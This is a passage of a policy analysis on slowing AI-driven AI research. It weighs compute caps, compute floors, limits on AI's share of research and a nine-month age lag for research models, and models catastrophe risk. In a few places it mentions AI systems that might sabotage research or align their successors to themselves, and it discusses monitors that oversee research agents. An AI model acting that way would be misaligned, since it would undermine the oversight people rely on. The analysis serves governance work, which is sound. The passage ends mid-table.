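The main argument for caps that rise on a schedule is that they let the leading companies advance slowly, which narrows the gap between what the companies do and what they could do, and so reduces the compute overhang. A rising cap also suits a government that does not know exactly where the danger begins. Felipecalerof argues that preparation is most useful just before dangerous capabilities appear, and that because nobody can time that moment, a slow approach is better than a stop that may come too early. The regulator could raise the cap faster or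 slower as evidence came in, or allow more research compute to a company with an approved safety case.

A weakness of a schedule is that whoever writes it may let the cap rise too fast. In Gan's scenario, a cap that lets total compute double every 12 months adds four and a half months of delay. A more generous schedule could easily add a delay smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Companies would also press for faster increases whenever the schedule was reviewed.

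A tax on research compute could rise with the amount a company uses, so that small developers pay nothing and the largest pay heavily for each additional chip. Companies would then give up their least valuable experiments first, whereas under a cap the allocation may be arbitrary. Felipecalerof favours a progressive tax on research compute up to a hard cap, plus a separate cap on the size of each run in case a company hides research under another name or puts its whole allowance into one huge run.

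Taxes fit a gradual harm better than a sudden one. A cap fixes the amount of compute and leaves the cost to the company uncertain, and a tax does the reverse. If the worry is a loop that runs away past some point, a government needs to control the amount. As the loop speeds up and research models become more productive, companies will also pay more for an hour of research compute, so a tax would lose force unless its rate rose at least as fast. Felipecalerof accepts this weakening and counts part of it as a benefit, because it releases pressure.

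A variable rate could in principle keep up, as could an automatic trigger that tightened the rules when a measure of acceleration passed a set threshold. Either would need up-to-date figures from inside the companies. A rate that a legislature sets once a year would always be out of date late in the takeoff period.

### Checking compliance

To enforce a cap on total compute, an inspector has to find a company's chips and add up their speed. To enforce a cap on growth, the inspector has to do this twice, and the first count has to be accurate, because a company that hid chips at the start could later bring them in without appearing to grow. Both caps have to be measured in operations per second rather than number of chips. Five H100s do the work of 16 older A100s, so a company could triple its compute by replacing its A100s one for one.

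Enforcing a cap on the size of training runs requires someone to see how the chips are used. A large training run is easier to monitor than research as a whole because it is a single job on many chips, while experiments are spread over thousands of small jobs. Felipecalerof suggests starting with the company's own records, which it must keep carefully to manage its chips, and checking them by subtracting the compute used to serve customers from the total. A dishonest company could report research compute as serving customers. It would have more trouble disguising a frontier training run that way, although methods for training one model across distant sites could eventually make this possible.

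For rules within one country, the AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors backed by government penalties should be enough. This approach can work with existing technology, and Anthropic has already given METR's staff a similar level of access. The project also wants software checks that a company would find hard to fake without physically tampering with its own data centres. One is an attestation from a protected part of a chip about which program ran there. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a company prove a statement about its computing without revealing the computation.

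Hardware could do more to enforce caps, but most of it has yet to be built or installed. Barnett describes proposals for two kinds of chip. One would enforce a cap on operations by counting its own operations and stopping when it had used up an allowance, which would reset each month or after an audit. The other would enforce a cap on hardware by reporting its location to a central registry. Neither helps much with chips already in use that lack the feature. The tools that the AI Futures Project says need quick development include network taps, which monitor the traffic between chips, and ways of converting data centres so that they can run models but not train them.

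International rules need this equipment far more. A state can tamper with hardware, interfere with supply chains and keep chips in places that inspectors never see. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, an imagined agreement between the United States and China, has each side declare its compute while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training runs may take place only in audited clusters. The plan depends on few chips being undeclared, and the project wants governments to start limiting undeclared chips now.

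Gan's paper on agreements gives a reason to include a growth cap in such an agreement. In his scenario, the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has just paused. Two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, because both sides' compute has kept growing and a secret restart would go faster. That leaves less time to detect cheating and respond. Under his assumptions about costs and national interests, both countries would choose to keep the agreement until about month 19. If monitoring costs half as much, this extends to month 32. If it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot hold even at the start.

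If compute grew more slowly, a country that cheated on a treaty would have fewer chips to restart with, so its AI development would advance more slowly. Inspectors could use the same chip inventories to enforce both a growth cap and the treaty. A domestic cap introduced early enough to work would also give them practice at counting chips before a treaty depended on it.

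## Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research

A cap on total compute leaves less for customers and safety researchers as well as for capability research. A compute floor sets a minimum share of compute that must go to a named use, such as outside customers or safety research, without limiting the total. Capability research gets what remains. In Gan's speed equation, floors lower the research share while total compute keeps growing.

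### From pacing to reallocation

Much of the current interest in this idea follows from "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on July 28, 2026. It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). IFP later put the number above 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape its wording.

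The letter warns that automated research could accelerate AI "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and that society may need the option to buy time. Since competition deters anyone from slowing down alone, it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

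In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi thinks so many people signed because of this restraint, since someone who considers a slowdown premature can still want the tools for one. The post also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the letter plays down the danger. He welcomes its admission that society may need time, but doubts that the security measures and oversight it mentions would contain a self-improving superintelligence.

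Fortune (2026) called the letter's language "notably careful and slightly vague", and IFP likewise objects that "pacing" could mean many different policies. IFP uses the term to mean shifting compute and talent to wider use of AI or to safety once a research activity crosses a danger threshold. Wider use includes serving customers and building specialised applications such as AlphaFold. Safety includes research on the models themselves and work that makes society more resilient, such as better biosecurity.

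The condition may help people who disagree about the loop agree on a policy, because someone who doubts that research automation will ever cross the threshold gives up little by accepting it. IFP also stresses that paced research could still improve AI much faster than today's research does. But it proposes no thresholds or shares, and it leaves open whether the government should influence where the freed resources go.

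### The proposed split

The AI Futures Project proposes that once companies reach the Automated Coder, each would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research, a tenth of the share it gets in Gan's scenario.

These figures are examples, and the project wants the government to adjust them as it measures how fast frontier capability is growing. Either floor alone could slow research if it were high enough. The project combines them so that companies can keep earning revenue while safety research grows. Unlike IFP's proposal, the floors don't cover talent, so a company could keep its best researchers on capability work, though they would have little compute.

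A minimum has to be set as a share of current compute to keep its effect. Gan recounts that in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on aligning superintelligence. A fixed amount like this becomes a smaller share of the total as a company's compute grows. If compute doubles every six months, 20 percent of today's total is 5 percent of next year's.

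A minimum share of compute for customers needs two more rules, because compute that serves customers can also help research. An outside firm could pay to use a company's model to generate training data or run the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, then grade the results and sell them back to the company. The company could also train on records of its customers' sessions. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data or anything else they retain from serving customers.

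A large minimum share for customers also requires enough demand. The share of compute serving them would jump from 45 to 70 percent, and the amount would then keep doubling every six months. Anthropic has said that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, so customers could probably absorb some of the increase. If demand ran out, the company could cut prices or leave chips idle. Leaving chips idle would slow research as much as using them to serve customers, but nobody would benefit from them.

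A regulator enforcing the safety floor would have difficulty telling what counts as safety research, because a company understands its own work far better than a regulator does and much research improves both safety and capability. To avoid making the regulator judge, the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results and code from all work on the safety compute. A company would then have little reason to use this compute for capability research, since it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

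But publishing everything could make the research less useful. A company might keep its production code and best algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, and its safety researchers would then not be studying the systems that matter. The project would allow some exceptions to publication, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask the auditors to approve others. The auditors would see the full records and make sure companies did not use the exceptions to hide capability progress.

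Nobody has tried such a rule, so the project would begin with a minimum of about 5 percent of compute for safety research. That is low enough to do little harm even if companies effectively spent all of it on capability research. The government would adjust the publication rules until the compute produced safety results without much capability progress, then raise the minimum to 25 percent.

### How much delay a smaller share brings

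The calculation that gave the effect of a release freeze works for any research share x, in percent, and any research elasticity ε. For the same model and date, research runs at m = (x/50)^ε times its full speed, and compute growth alone doubles research speed every D = 6/ε months. The takeoff period then ends at the month T for which

m × (2^(T/D) − 1) = 2^(18/D) − 1

If the research share falls from 50 to 25 percent and the elasticity is one half, m is 0.71. With D at 12 months, T is 22.1 months. Gan reports the same result and adds that the delay rises from 4.1 to 7.5 months if compute does not grow.

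The table applies the formula to other shares and elasticities, fitting each column to 18 months at full speed as before.

| Research share | Elasticity of one quarter | Elasticity of one half | Elasticity of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 40 percent | 18.8 months | 19.3 months | 19.7 months |
| 25 percent | 20.6 months | 22.1 months | 23.4 months |
| 10 percent | 24.3 months | 28.2 months | 31.0 months |
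| 7.7 percent | 25.5 months | 30.0 months | 33.2 months |
| 5 percent | 27.5 months | 33.1 months | 36.9 months |

Small cuts cause little delay at any of these elasticities. Cutting the compute for capability research by a fifth delays the end by less than two months. A one-year delay requires a cut of more than three quarters, even at an elasticity of one. These figures depend on the same assumed inputs as Gan's other results.

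Gan chose 7.7 percent because it delays the end of the takeoff period by exactly 12 months, the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would need to catch up. The project's own figure of 5 percent would make the delay about three months longer. But the project expects the safety compute to advance capability too, by as much as another 5 percent of compute would. With an effective research share of 10 percent, the takeoff lasts 28.2 months, which keeps the delay within 12 months.

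The length of the takeoff also depends on how much of their compute companies now give to capability research. If they give 65 percent, the drop to an effective 10 percent is larger, and the takeoff would last about 30 months.

Most of this delay comes early. With an effective share of 10 percent from the start, a company would take about 24.5 months to cover the first half of the capability range, instead of 15 at full speed. The second half would take 3.7 months instead of 2.9, a smaller delay because the company's compute would have kept growing in the meantime. The AI Futures Project considers this a drawback of constant floors, since it would rather have the extra time late in the takeoff, when AI systems are more dangerous and also more useful for safety work.

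Floors that begin or tighten later would put more of the delay in the later part of the takeoff. If the same floors took effect only at the halfway point, the upper half would take six months and the whole takeoff about 21 months. The total delay would be much smaller, about three months, but all of it would come while the feedback was strongest. A ban on compute growth at the same point would delay the takeoff by only about eight days, so floors are the more useful response at a high alert tier. A government could also introduce modest floors at a low tier and raise them as capability grew.

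### Who gives up the compute

A minimum share of compute for safety research may not, on its own, slow capability research. Suppose a government raises the safety share from 5 to 25 percent and lets the company decide where the compute comes from. If the company takes it from customers, capability research stays at 50 percent of compute and every new capability arrives on its original date. If the company takes it from capability research, that share falls to 30 percent and the takeoff lasts 21 months instead of 18.

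A company required to reserve a minimum share of compute for safety research would probably take that compute from customers rather than from its other research. Gan cites a financial filing in which Anthropic describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab". Since Anthropic also has more demand than it can serve, he infers that it values extra compute for research more than the revenue it could earn by selling that compute to customers. If he is right, a minimum share for safety research would have much effect on the research feedback loop only if customers were also guaranteed a minimum share.

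In a paper on compute allocation, Gan asks whether a regulator should prefer to take compute from customers or from capability research. The regulator in his model wants to reduce the danger as much as possible for a given loss of service to customers. Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately, while taking it from capability research reduces their service later, because it delays both better models and the end of the takeoff, when capability research releases compute.

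The better source of extra safety compute therefore depends on how much of the released compute could serve customers. Gan calculates that customers are the better source if their share of compute after the takeoff is above 63.5 percent. Below that, capability research should contribute too. If all the released compute could go to customers at once, their share would be 95 percent, and they should give up the compute needed for safety. If none of it could, perhaps because data centres built for training suit customers badly, their share would stay at 45 percent, and capability research should also contribute.

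The 63.5 percent applies if customers are allowed to lose 11.5 percent of the service they would otherwise receive during the takeoff, with later service discounted slightly. The compute this frees would raise the safety share from 5 to 14.8 percent without delaying research. Taking the same compute from capability research would delay the end of the takeoff by about 1.2 months.

Changing the assumptions can reverse the answer:

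| Assumption | Cheaper source of safety compute |
|---|---|
| Research share above 64 percent, or elasticity below 0.31 | Capability research, however much compute customers could use afterwards |
| Research share below 42 percent, or elasticity above 0.85 | Customers, even if they could use none of the released compute |
| Customers may lose 34.5 percent of their service | Capability research, however much compute customers could use afterwards |

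When research has a large share of compute or responds weakly to it, losing a little compute delays it less. Allowing customers to lose more service also favours taking compute from research, because customers who have already given up a lot miss each further unit more. If the value of extra service falls off faster than in Gan's main case, the threshold can rise to 240 percent, a share customers could never reach, so research should always contribute; if it falls off more slowly, the threshold drops to 43 percent. The threshold barely changes with the length of the takeoff, staying between about 60 and 64 percent at 9, 18 and 36 months.

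Actual research shares are close to 64 percent, the point where the answer changes. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. The 73 percent figure mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, from which Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research. But that figure covers more than research, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

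The recent accounts give some support for taking the compute from research but do not settle the question. A government that wants to slow AI-driven AI research has a simpler reason to take compute from research, since taking it only from customers would not slow that work.

Gan and the AI Futures Project also differ on timing. If the extra compute for safety research comes out of customers' share, Gan's best plan that changes the shares only once gives safety research about 26 percent of compute for roughly the first year of the takeoff, then returns it to 5 percent. The higher share comes first because early safety knowledge protects every later model, and customers lose less while compute is scarce and models are weaker. The AI Futures Project would start at 5 percent and raise the share later, because it first needs to find out whether the publication rules work.

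A government could do both by running the trial before the takeoff begins. The project recommends piloting a minimum safety share of roughly 5 to 20 percent of compute now. The case for having the safety share peak early would be weaker if safety research became much more productive as models improved. In Gan's model, the productivity of safety research would have to more than triple over the takeoff before it could make sense for safety's share to rise relative to customers' share.

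### Ways around the floors

Minimum shares require better records of compute use than companies seem to keep. Gan quotes Anthropic's statement that it assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The company's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety comes from best-effort labels for one week. Auditors with employee-level access could check more careful labels. The AI Futures Project thinks harsh penalties and interviews with whistleblowers might be enough without such audits.

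Labelling errors matter more when the research share is small. Suppose a company reports 5 percent of its total compute as customer service but uses it for capability research. If research officially has 45 percent, this shortens the takeoff by about 0.6 months. If it officially has only 5 percent, the hidden compute doubles the research share, and the takeoff ends almost five months sooner. Strict floors delay research more, but they also need more accurate auditing.

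Safety work that advances capability has a similar effect even when the company labels everything honestly. The table shows how long the takeoff would last under the 70 and 25 percent floors, depending on how much of the safety compute effectively adds to capability research. It uses an elasticity of one half.

| Part of the safety compute that advances capability | Takeoff period |
|---|---|
| None | 33.1 months |
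| One fifth, as the AI Futures Project assumes | 28.2 months |
| One half | 24.4 months |
| All | 21.0 months |

The fraction is a guess, and the delay ranges from 3 to 15 months depending on its value. Gan finds that when a regulator must fix the shares in advance, it is more valuable to know whether safety work also advances capability than to know how productive that work is. These spillovers change how much time and customer service are lost under a given rule, and therefore how much compute the regulator can reserve for safety.

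Publication discourages companies from deliberately doing capability research, but it does not prevent honest safety work from making models more capable. It would also pass those improvements to competitors, including foreign ones. In a second version from the AI Futures Project, auditors would confirm that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights in its frontier models. The government would then set the minimum share based on those gains. This keeps more of the results private, but it requires the judgments that publication was meant to avoid.

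Companies could also stockpile training data before the floors begin, as they could before a pause. In Gan's scenario, a company that spent its usual 50 percent research share on this for the month before the floors began would use as much compute as a 5 percent share would allow for all capability research in the first six and a half months. It would still need compute to train on the data, so the stockpile could not replace all of the lost research. But a company approaching a known alert threshold would have a reason and the time to build one. A government could reduce this advantage by introducing the floors at short notice, or by requiring companies to report large data-generation runs before they reach the threshold.

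## Limits on the AI systems used in research

Under a compute floor, a company can still use its newest model on whatever research compute it keeps. Other rules could restrict the use of improved models in further research. A government could cap the share of research that AI agents do, cap the capability of the models researchers use, or require those models to have reached a minimum age. All three would take effect through the productivity term in Gan's equation.

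### How much of the research AI does

A cap on AI's share of the work must define which work is counted, and the choice matters a great deal. Anthropic attributes more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026 to its AI model, Claude, but says Claude "led" only 26 percent of its AI research in August.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines the code figure as the share of lines merged into production that the company can attribute to Claude. People probably wrote less of the code than the figure suggests, because the attribution system has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90 percent or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

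IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic based the research figure on about 15,000 model-development tasks, collected from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. The company sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the automation on a scale developed by Epoch AI.

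The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 was 26 percent, up from less than 1 percent in February. In August, more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

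Anthropic could therefore put AI's share at 26, 80 or 90 percent, depending on what it counts, and it produced all of these figures itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that companies share no standard method. A binding cap would also give a company a reason to rate a task AL3 instead of AL4, and the difference between close direction and supervision is vague enough to allow it.

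### What a cap on the share would permit

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report the fraction of research contributions that AI produces. A government could turn this indicator into a limit. Suppose people produce an amount H of research and AI produces M. If AI may supply at most a share s of the total, people must supply at least 1 − s of it:

H ≥ (1 − s) × (H + M)

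Dividing both sides by 1 − s gives the largest total the cap permits:

H + M ≤ H / (1 − s)

| Maximum AI share | Maximum total, as a multiple of human output |
|---|---|
| 26 percent | 1.35 |
| 50 percent | 2 |
| 80 percent | 5 |
| 90 percent | 10 |
| 95 percent | 20 |

The bound rises steeply at high shares. A one-percentage-point error in measuring the share changes the permitted total by about 2 percent under a 50 percent cap, but by about 25 percent under a 95 percent cap. A loose cap would therefore need very accurate measurement, and even then it would restrict little.

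If human output, H, stays fixed, however, any binding cap, s, on AI's share of research labour stops the research feedback loop from accelerating. In Chan and colleagues' formula, progress accelerates because research labour grows with the quality of AI software, A. Under the cap, research labour cannot exceed H / (1 − s), so it stops growing. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(−β), which falls as ideas get harder to find. A company could speed up once, by raising AI's share to the cap, but after that it could add research labour only by hiring people.

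But AI also raises human output by helping people with the work they still do. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude had written exactly 80 percent of that code, the engineer's own 20 percent would be 1.6 times their whole output in 2024, and the total would exceed the bound of five. If AI help multiplies human output by h, the bound becomes h × H / (1 − s). If h keeps rising as models improve, the loop can continue through gains in human productivity while AI's measured share stays under the cap.

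METR (2026) makes a related criticism of a risk report that Anthropic published in February. It says the report's argument leaves out the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating it fully.

The bound also treats all contributions as equally valuable. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very little value. The bound for 90 percent is a tenfold increase. The bound can also be too low, because one AI-designed training method could matter more than thousands of human code changes. A company far below its cap could therefore still accelerate.

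A company could exploit a cap on AI's share of research contributions by having its staff produce extra work of little value. Under an 80 percent cap, each additional unit of human work permits four more units of AI work. Counting hours instead of contributions would make this tactic more expensive, but an hour of a person's work is hard to compare with an hour of an AI agent's.

Even an accurate limit on output would not determine how fast AI progresses. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would double in speed if staff worked about five times as fast. Anthropic has estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observes. The post takes this to mean about 40 times, and its author is very sceptical of the estimate. If more output were as useful as faster work, a cap of 80 percent would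 put the bound at five, and a cap of 97.5 percent would put it at 40. More output is probably less useful, because some research steps have to wait for the results of others.

Asking staff how much AI helps them is unlikely to settle the question. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research employees, the median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

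A rule that reserved particular steps for people, such as choosing experiments or approving code, would avoid some of these problems. Research could then go only as fast as people completed those steps, even if they did more work elsewhere. At Anthropic, human review has already become a bottleneck as Claude has written more code, and a Claude reviewer now also checks proposed changes before they are merged. A rule requiring human approval would keep that bottleneck in place, unless staff started approving changes they had barely read.

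### A cap on the capability of research models

A capability cap restricts which models can do AI research, without limiting the share of the work that AI does. The AI Futures Project suggests allowing only models below a set score on an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a threshold that could rise over time. At the extreme, a government could ban the use of AI in AI research, though the project considers a limit on the models' age more sustainable.

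In Gan's equation, a fixed threshold works like a lasting freeze on internal use. It adds about a year to the takeoff period if set at the first Automated Coder's level, but less than two months if set halfway through the capability range. The AI Futures Project thinks a fixed threshold would be feasible in a single country only if it was fairly high. A low one would presumably leave that country's researchers with weaker tools than their foreign rivals for as long as it lasted.

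Because the cap depends on an index score, a company could stay under it by training a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at most other things on the index. The project suggests making this harder by focusing the score on risky capabilities such as research automation. Regulators would still have to test every model and keep revising the tests, whereas an age limit requires only the date training ended.

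### A minimum age for research models

The AI Futures Project's best guess at a workable rule is a research-model lag, under which companies may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The project thinks this rule is competitive with the compute floors, but says it has not evaluated the lag in as much depth.

Gan models the lag by giving researchers the productivity of an earlier model. Let F stand for capability, which runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the end of the takeoff period. Productivity rises tenfold over that range, so a company that switches to a model ℓ months old keeps this fraction of its research speed:

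10^(F(t − ℓ) − F(t))

This fraction is smaller when capability has been rising faster. On Gan's full-speed path, suddenly switching to a nine-month-old model would cut research to 83 percent of its previous speed at the start of the takeoff period, 66 percent nine months into it and 15 percent at the end. If new models were no better at research than old ones, the switch would not slow research. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that people who doubt rapid self-improvement might accept the rule, because they would expect it to have little effect.

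The table compares a nine-month lag with halving the research share, for takeoffs of different lengths. The results come from solving Gan's equation with his other assumed inputs, including the tenfold rise in productivity.

| Takeoff period at full speed | With a nine-month lag | With half the usual research share |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 16.5 months | 11.7 months |
| 18 months | 25.6 months | 22.1 months |
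| 36 months | 43.3 months | 41.4 months |

The lag adds about seven and a half months in each case. In a fast takeoff, a nine-month-old model is much weaker than the newest one. In a slow takeoff, the gap is smaller but lasts longer. Halving the research share adds less time to a fast takeoff than to a slow one, so the lag has a clear advantage if the main worry is a very fast loop.

Gan finds that delaying the end of an 18-month takeoff by 12 months requires a lag of 21 months, and that the same delay to a 36-month takeoff requires 22 months. The lag must be longer than the delay because the older models keep improving too, and total compute keeps growing.

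Several rules could produce a 12-month delay, but they would put it in different parts of the takeoff period:

| Rule from the start of the takeoff period | First half of the capability range | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 months | 2.9 months |
| Research share of 7.7 percent | 26.2 months | 3.8 months |
| 21-month lag | 22.5 months | 7.6 months |
| Research models no stronger than the first Automated Coder | 20.9 months | 9.2 months |

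The lag causes more of its delay late. The progress that would have taken the last six months at full speed takes about 13 months under a 21-month lag, which accounts for seven of the 12 months of delay. A smaller research share causes most of its delay before then.

The lag would also work well as a late response. If a government imposed a nine-month lag when a company was halfway through the capability range, the company's researchers would immediately have to go back to a much weaker model. The second half of the range would then take 7.7 months instead of 2.9, a delay of almost five months. Compute floors introduced at the same point would add about three months.

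The model probably understates the effect at the start. Extending Gan's capability path backward implies that a model from 21 months before the Automated Coder would have about three quarters of the Automated Coder's research productivity, which seems far too high. In the 15 months before May 2026, Claude went from writing very little of Anthropic's merged code to writing most of it. If models improve this quickly just before the Automated Coder, a lag shorter than 21 months could produce the same delay.

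An old model can also improve without new training, for example through better tools or more computing time per task. If further training did not reset a model's age under the rule, a company could improve an old model much more, for example by training it on the outputs of the company's newest model, and still use it for research. The rule would have to treat a model that has been trained further as a new one.

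### Models that reach the public first

The age limit does not apply to sales, so a company could earn money from a new model for nine months before using it in research. People outside the company would have time to find the model's flaws before it helped build its successor. The AI Futures Project adds that the lag would delay when AI systems could sabotage research or align the next model to themselves.

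Early release has a drawback if the rule covers only one country, because foreign developers could use an American model in their own research months before the company that built it could. A company worried about this might restrict access to the model or not sell it at all, since the rule does not require a release. If the company sold the model without restrictions, the lag could narrow America's lead by more than the slowdown in American research alone would.

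### Deciding what counts as AI research

Checking a model's age should be fairly simple, since a company can record which model handled each request. Anthropic already passes every agent action on its most-used internal platform through a monitor before the action takes effect. Similar software could refuse research requests to a model that was too new. Auditors would have to make sure staff did not bypass this software by using public products or another company's model.

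Deciding which requests are AI research is harder. The AI Futures Project says auditors must be able to judge from a model's activity whether it is conducting or assisting AI research, and thinks this is feasible after some iteration. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI research and development as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. It defines automation as any use of AI that accelerates this work. Under these broad definitions, an agent that helps hire engineers or schedules their meetings would count as automating AI research.

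Anthropic describes cases that show how it could be hard to separate AI research from other work. In one, Claude found the setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which is clearly AI research under CSET's definition. In another, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce errors in the interface through which other software uses Anthropic's models. Those fixes help customers, but they could also help researchers who use the same interface.

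People could check only a tiny fraction of such decisions. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working on the platform at any one time in August, and Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Anthropic's system for reviewing completed work flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and escalates about 50 to people. An AI classifier that misjudged one decision in a thousand would make a million errors in a month like August.

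Requiring a company to use older models for all internal work, with a short list of exceptions, would be easier to enforce because auditors would examine only the exceptions. It would also prevent the company's lawyers and accountants from using new models, even though their work has little effect on capability research.

#### Exceptions for safety work, testing and monitoring

The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exceptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

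Testing needs some exception, because a company cannot find out whether a new model is dangerous without running it. But researchers can use the same tests to learn which training methods worked. Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem, since a model has to attempt tasks during training. The rule could allow this but prohibit companies from using a new model to write training data for its successor or design the successor's experiments.

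The case for exempting monitoring from the rule is strong where the monitored model is new, as in testing and customer service, because an older monitor might miss what a stronger model is doing. The case is weaker for monitoring research agents, which the rule would require to be at least nine months old.

Safety research is the exception most open to abuse, because so much of it could also advance capability. In an April 2026 project, Anthropic had Claude agents work on how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people had closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, but it suggests that safety research could lose a lot without the newest AI. But better ways of supervising strong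 models could also help a company train stronger ones.

One option from the AI Futures Project is to let new models work on safety only with the compute a company reserves for published safety research, and to ban AI-driven safety research on the rest of its compute. During a sample week in July, about 12 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI-driven research went to safety. If that proportion held, an exception for safety would leave about 88 percent of this compute under the age rule. Without the publication requirement, a company could easily expand the exception by labeling other research as safety research.

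### Everyday tools

An objection to all three rules is that engineers would lose tools they use every day. Many have reorganised their work around AI, so a ban could delay their work by far more than the time it takes to type the code by hand. This is a serious objection to a total ban or to a share cap well below current use.

It is weaker against an age limit, because older models remain allowed. Under a nine-month limit, Anthropic's staff in August 2026 could have used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025. As of May 2026, one employee quoted by Anthropic had personally written no code for about five months, so models available around the end of 2025 were already good enough to take over that person's coding. This is only one example, but it suggests engineers would keep much of the everyday help.

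Engineers restricted to older models would lose more help with difficult work than with routine work. According to Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. With a model from the start of that period, an engineer would have to correct or take over far more of these tasks. The rule is meant to restrict AI's use for such work, because an AI system that can handle open-ended problems accelerates research more than one that writes routine code.

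A gradual start would avoid taking tools away suddenly. Staff could keep the models they had when the rule began but would get nothing newer for nine months. After that, each new model would become available once it was nine months old. By Gan's equation, phasing in the lag this way from the start of the takeoff period would end that period only about ten days sooner than imposing it in full immediately. The difference could be larger if the equation understates how quickly models improve before the Automated Coder. A phase-in would be much less effective if the government started it late in the takeoff period, because researchers would keep a model that was already very strong.

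## Whether slower research is safer research

If a rule adds a year to the takeoff period, its effect on the risk of a catastrophe depends mostly on what safety researchers learn in that year. Companies still build the same dangerous models, only later, and they may run each one for longer.

### Two kinds of danger

The hazard formula Gan uses for risk ceilings separates two kinds of danger, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from operating a model and builds up every month. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger model and depends on how far capability advances, not how long the advance takes.

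Suppose first that safety research achieves nothing. The total hazard over the takeoff period is then

H = ∫ h(F) × t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

Here F is capability (from 0 to 1), h is state hazard per month, k is step hazard per unit of capability, and t′(F) is the months a company spends per unit of capability. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A company that slows down spends more months at every level, so the first integral grows. The second stays the same because the company still takes every step, so slower research is more dangerous in this case.

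Safety knowledge can reverse that result, because it reduces both hazards for every later model. In Gan's scenario, a year of safety research at the usual 5 percent of compute removes 64 percent of all later hazard. A month's pause is worthwhile if the knowledge gained in it prevents more danger than the company adds by running its current model for another month:

net hazard avoided per month = m × A − w

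In this formula, m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of the model in use. At the start of the takeoff period, the result is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls as the company advances, because less hazard lies ahead and the current model becomes more dangerous. At the usual safety share, it turns negative just before month 16 of 18.

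These numbers depend on the same judgments as Gan's risk ceiling, including the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. He also assumes that state hazard and step hazard each make up half the danger.

### What each measure does to the risk

Gan compares compute floors, a research-model lag and a pause, each set to delay some capability milestone by about 12 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the floors raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the lag raises it by 16.8. The lag does more harm because it adds most of its time late, when each extra month is spent running a very dangerous model. A 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period lowers the probability by 4.7 points, for a reason related to compute growth rather than safety research.

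These effects are much smaller if Gan holds fixed the danger of each model rather than the 75 percent risk at full speed. A full-speed takeoff then ends in catastrophe 99.6 percent of the time, and each of the three measures changes that figure by less than half a percentage point, in the same direction as before.

Safety research presumably does some good, so Gan also compares the measures under ten sets of assumptions about how it works. The sets differ in how productive the research is, whether stronger models make it more productive, and how much early knowledge still protects later models. In some, safety work also advances capability, or the danger continues after the takeoff period. The table gives the change in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points.

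| Measure | Main scenario | Range over the ten versions |
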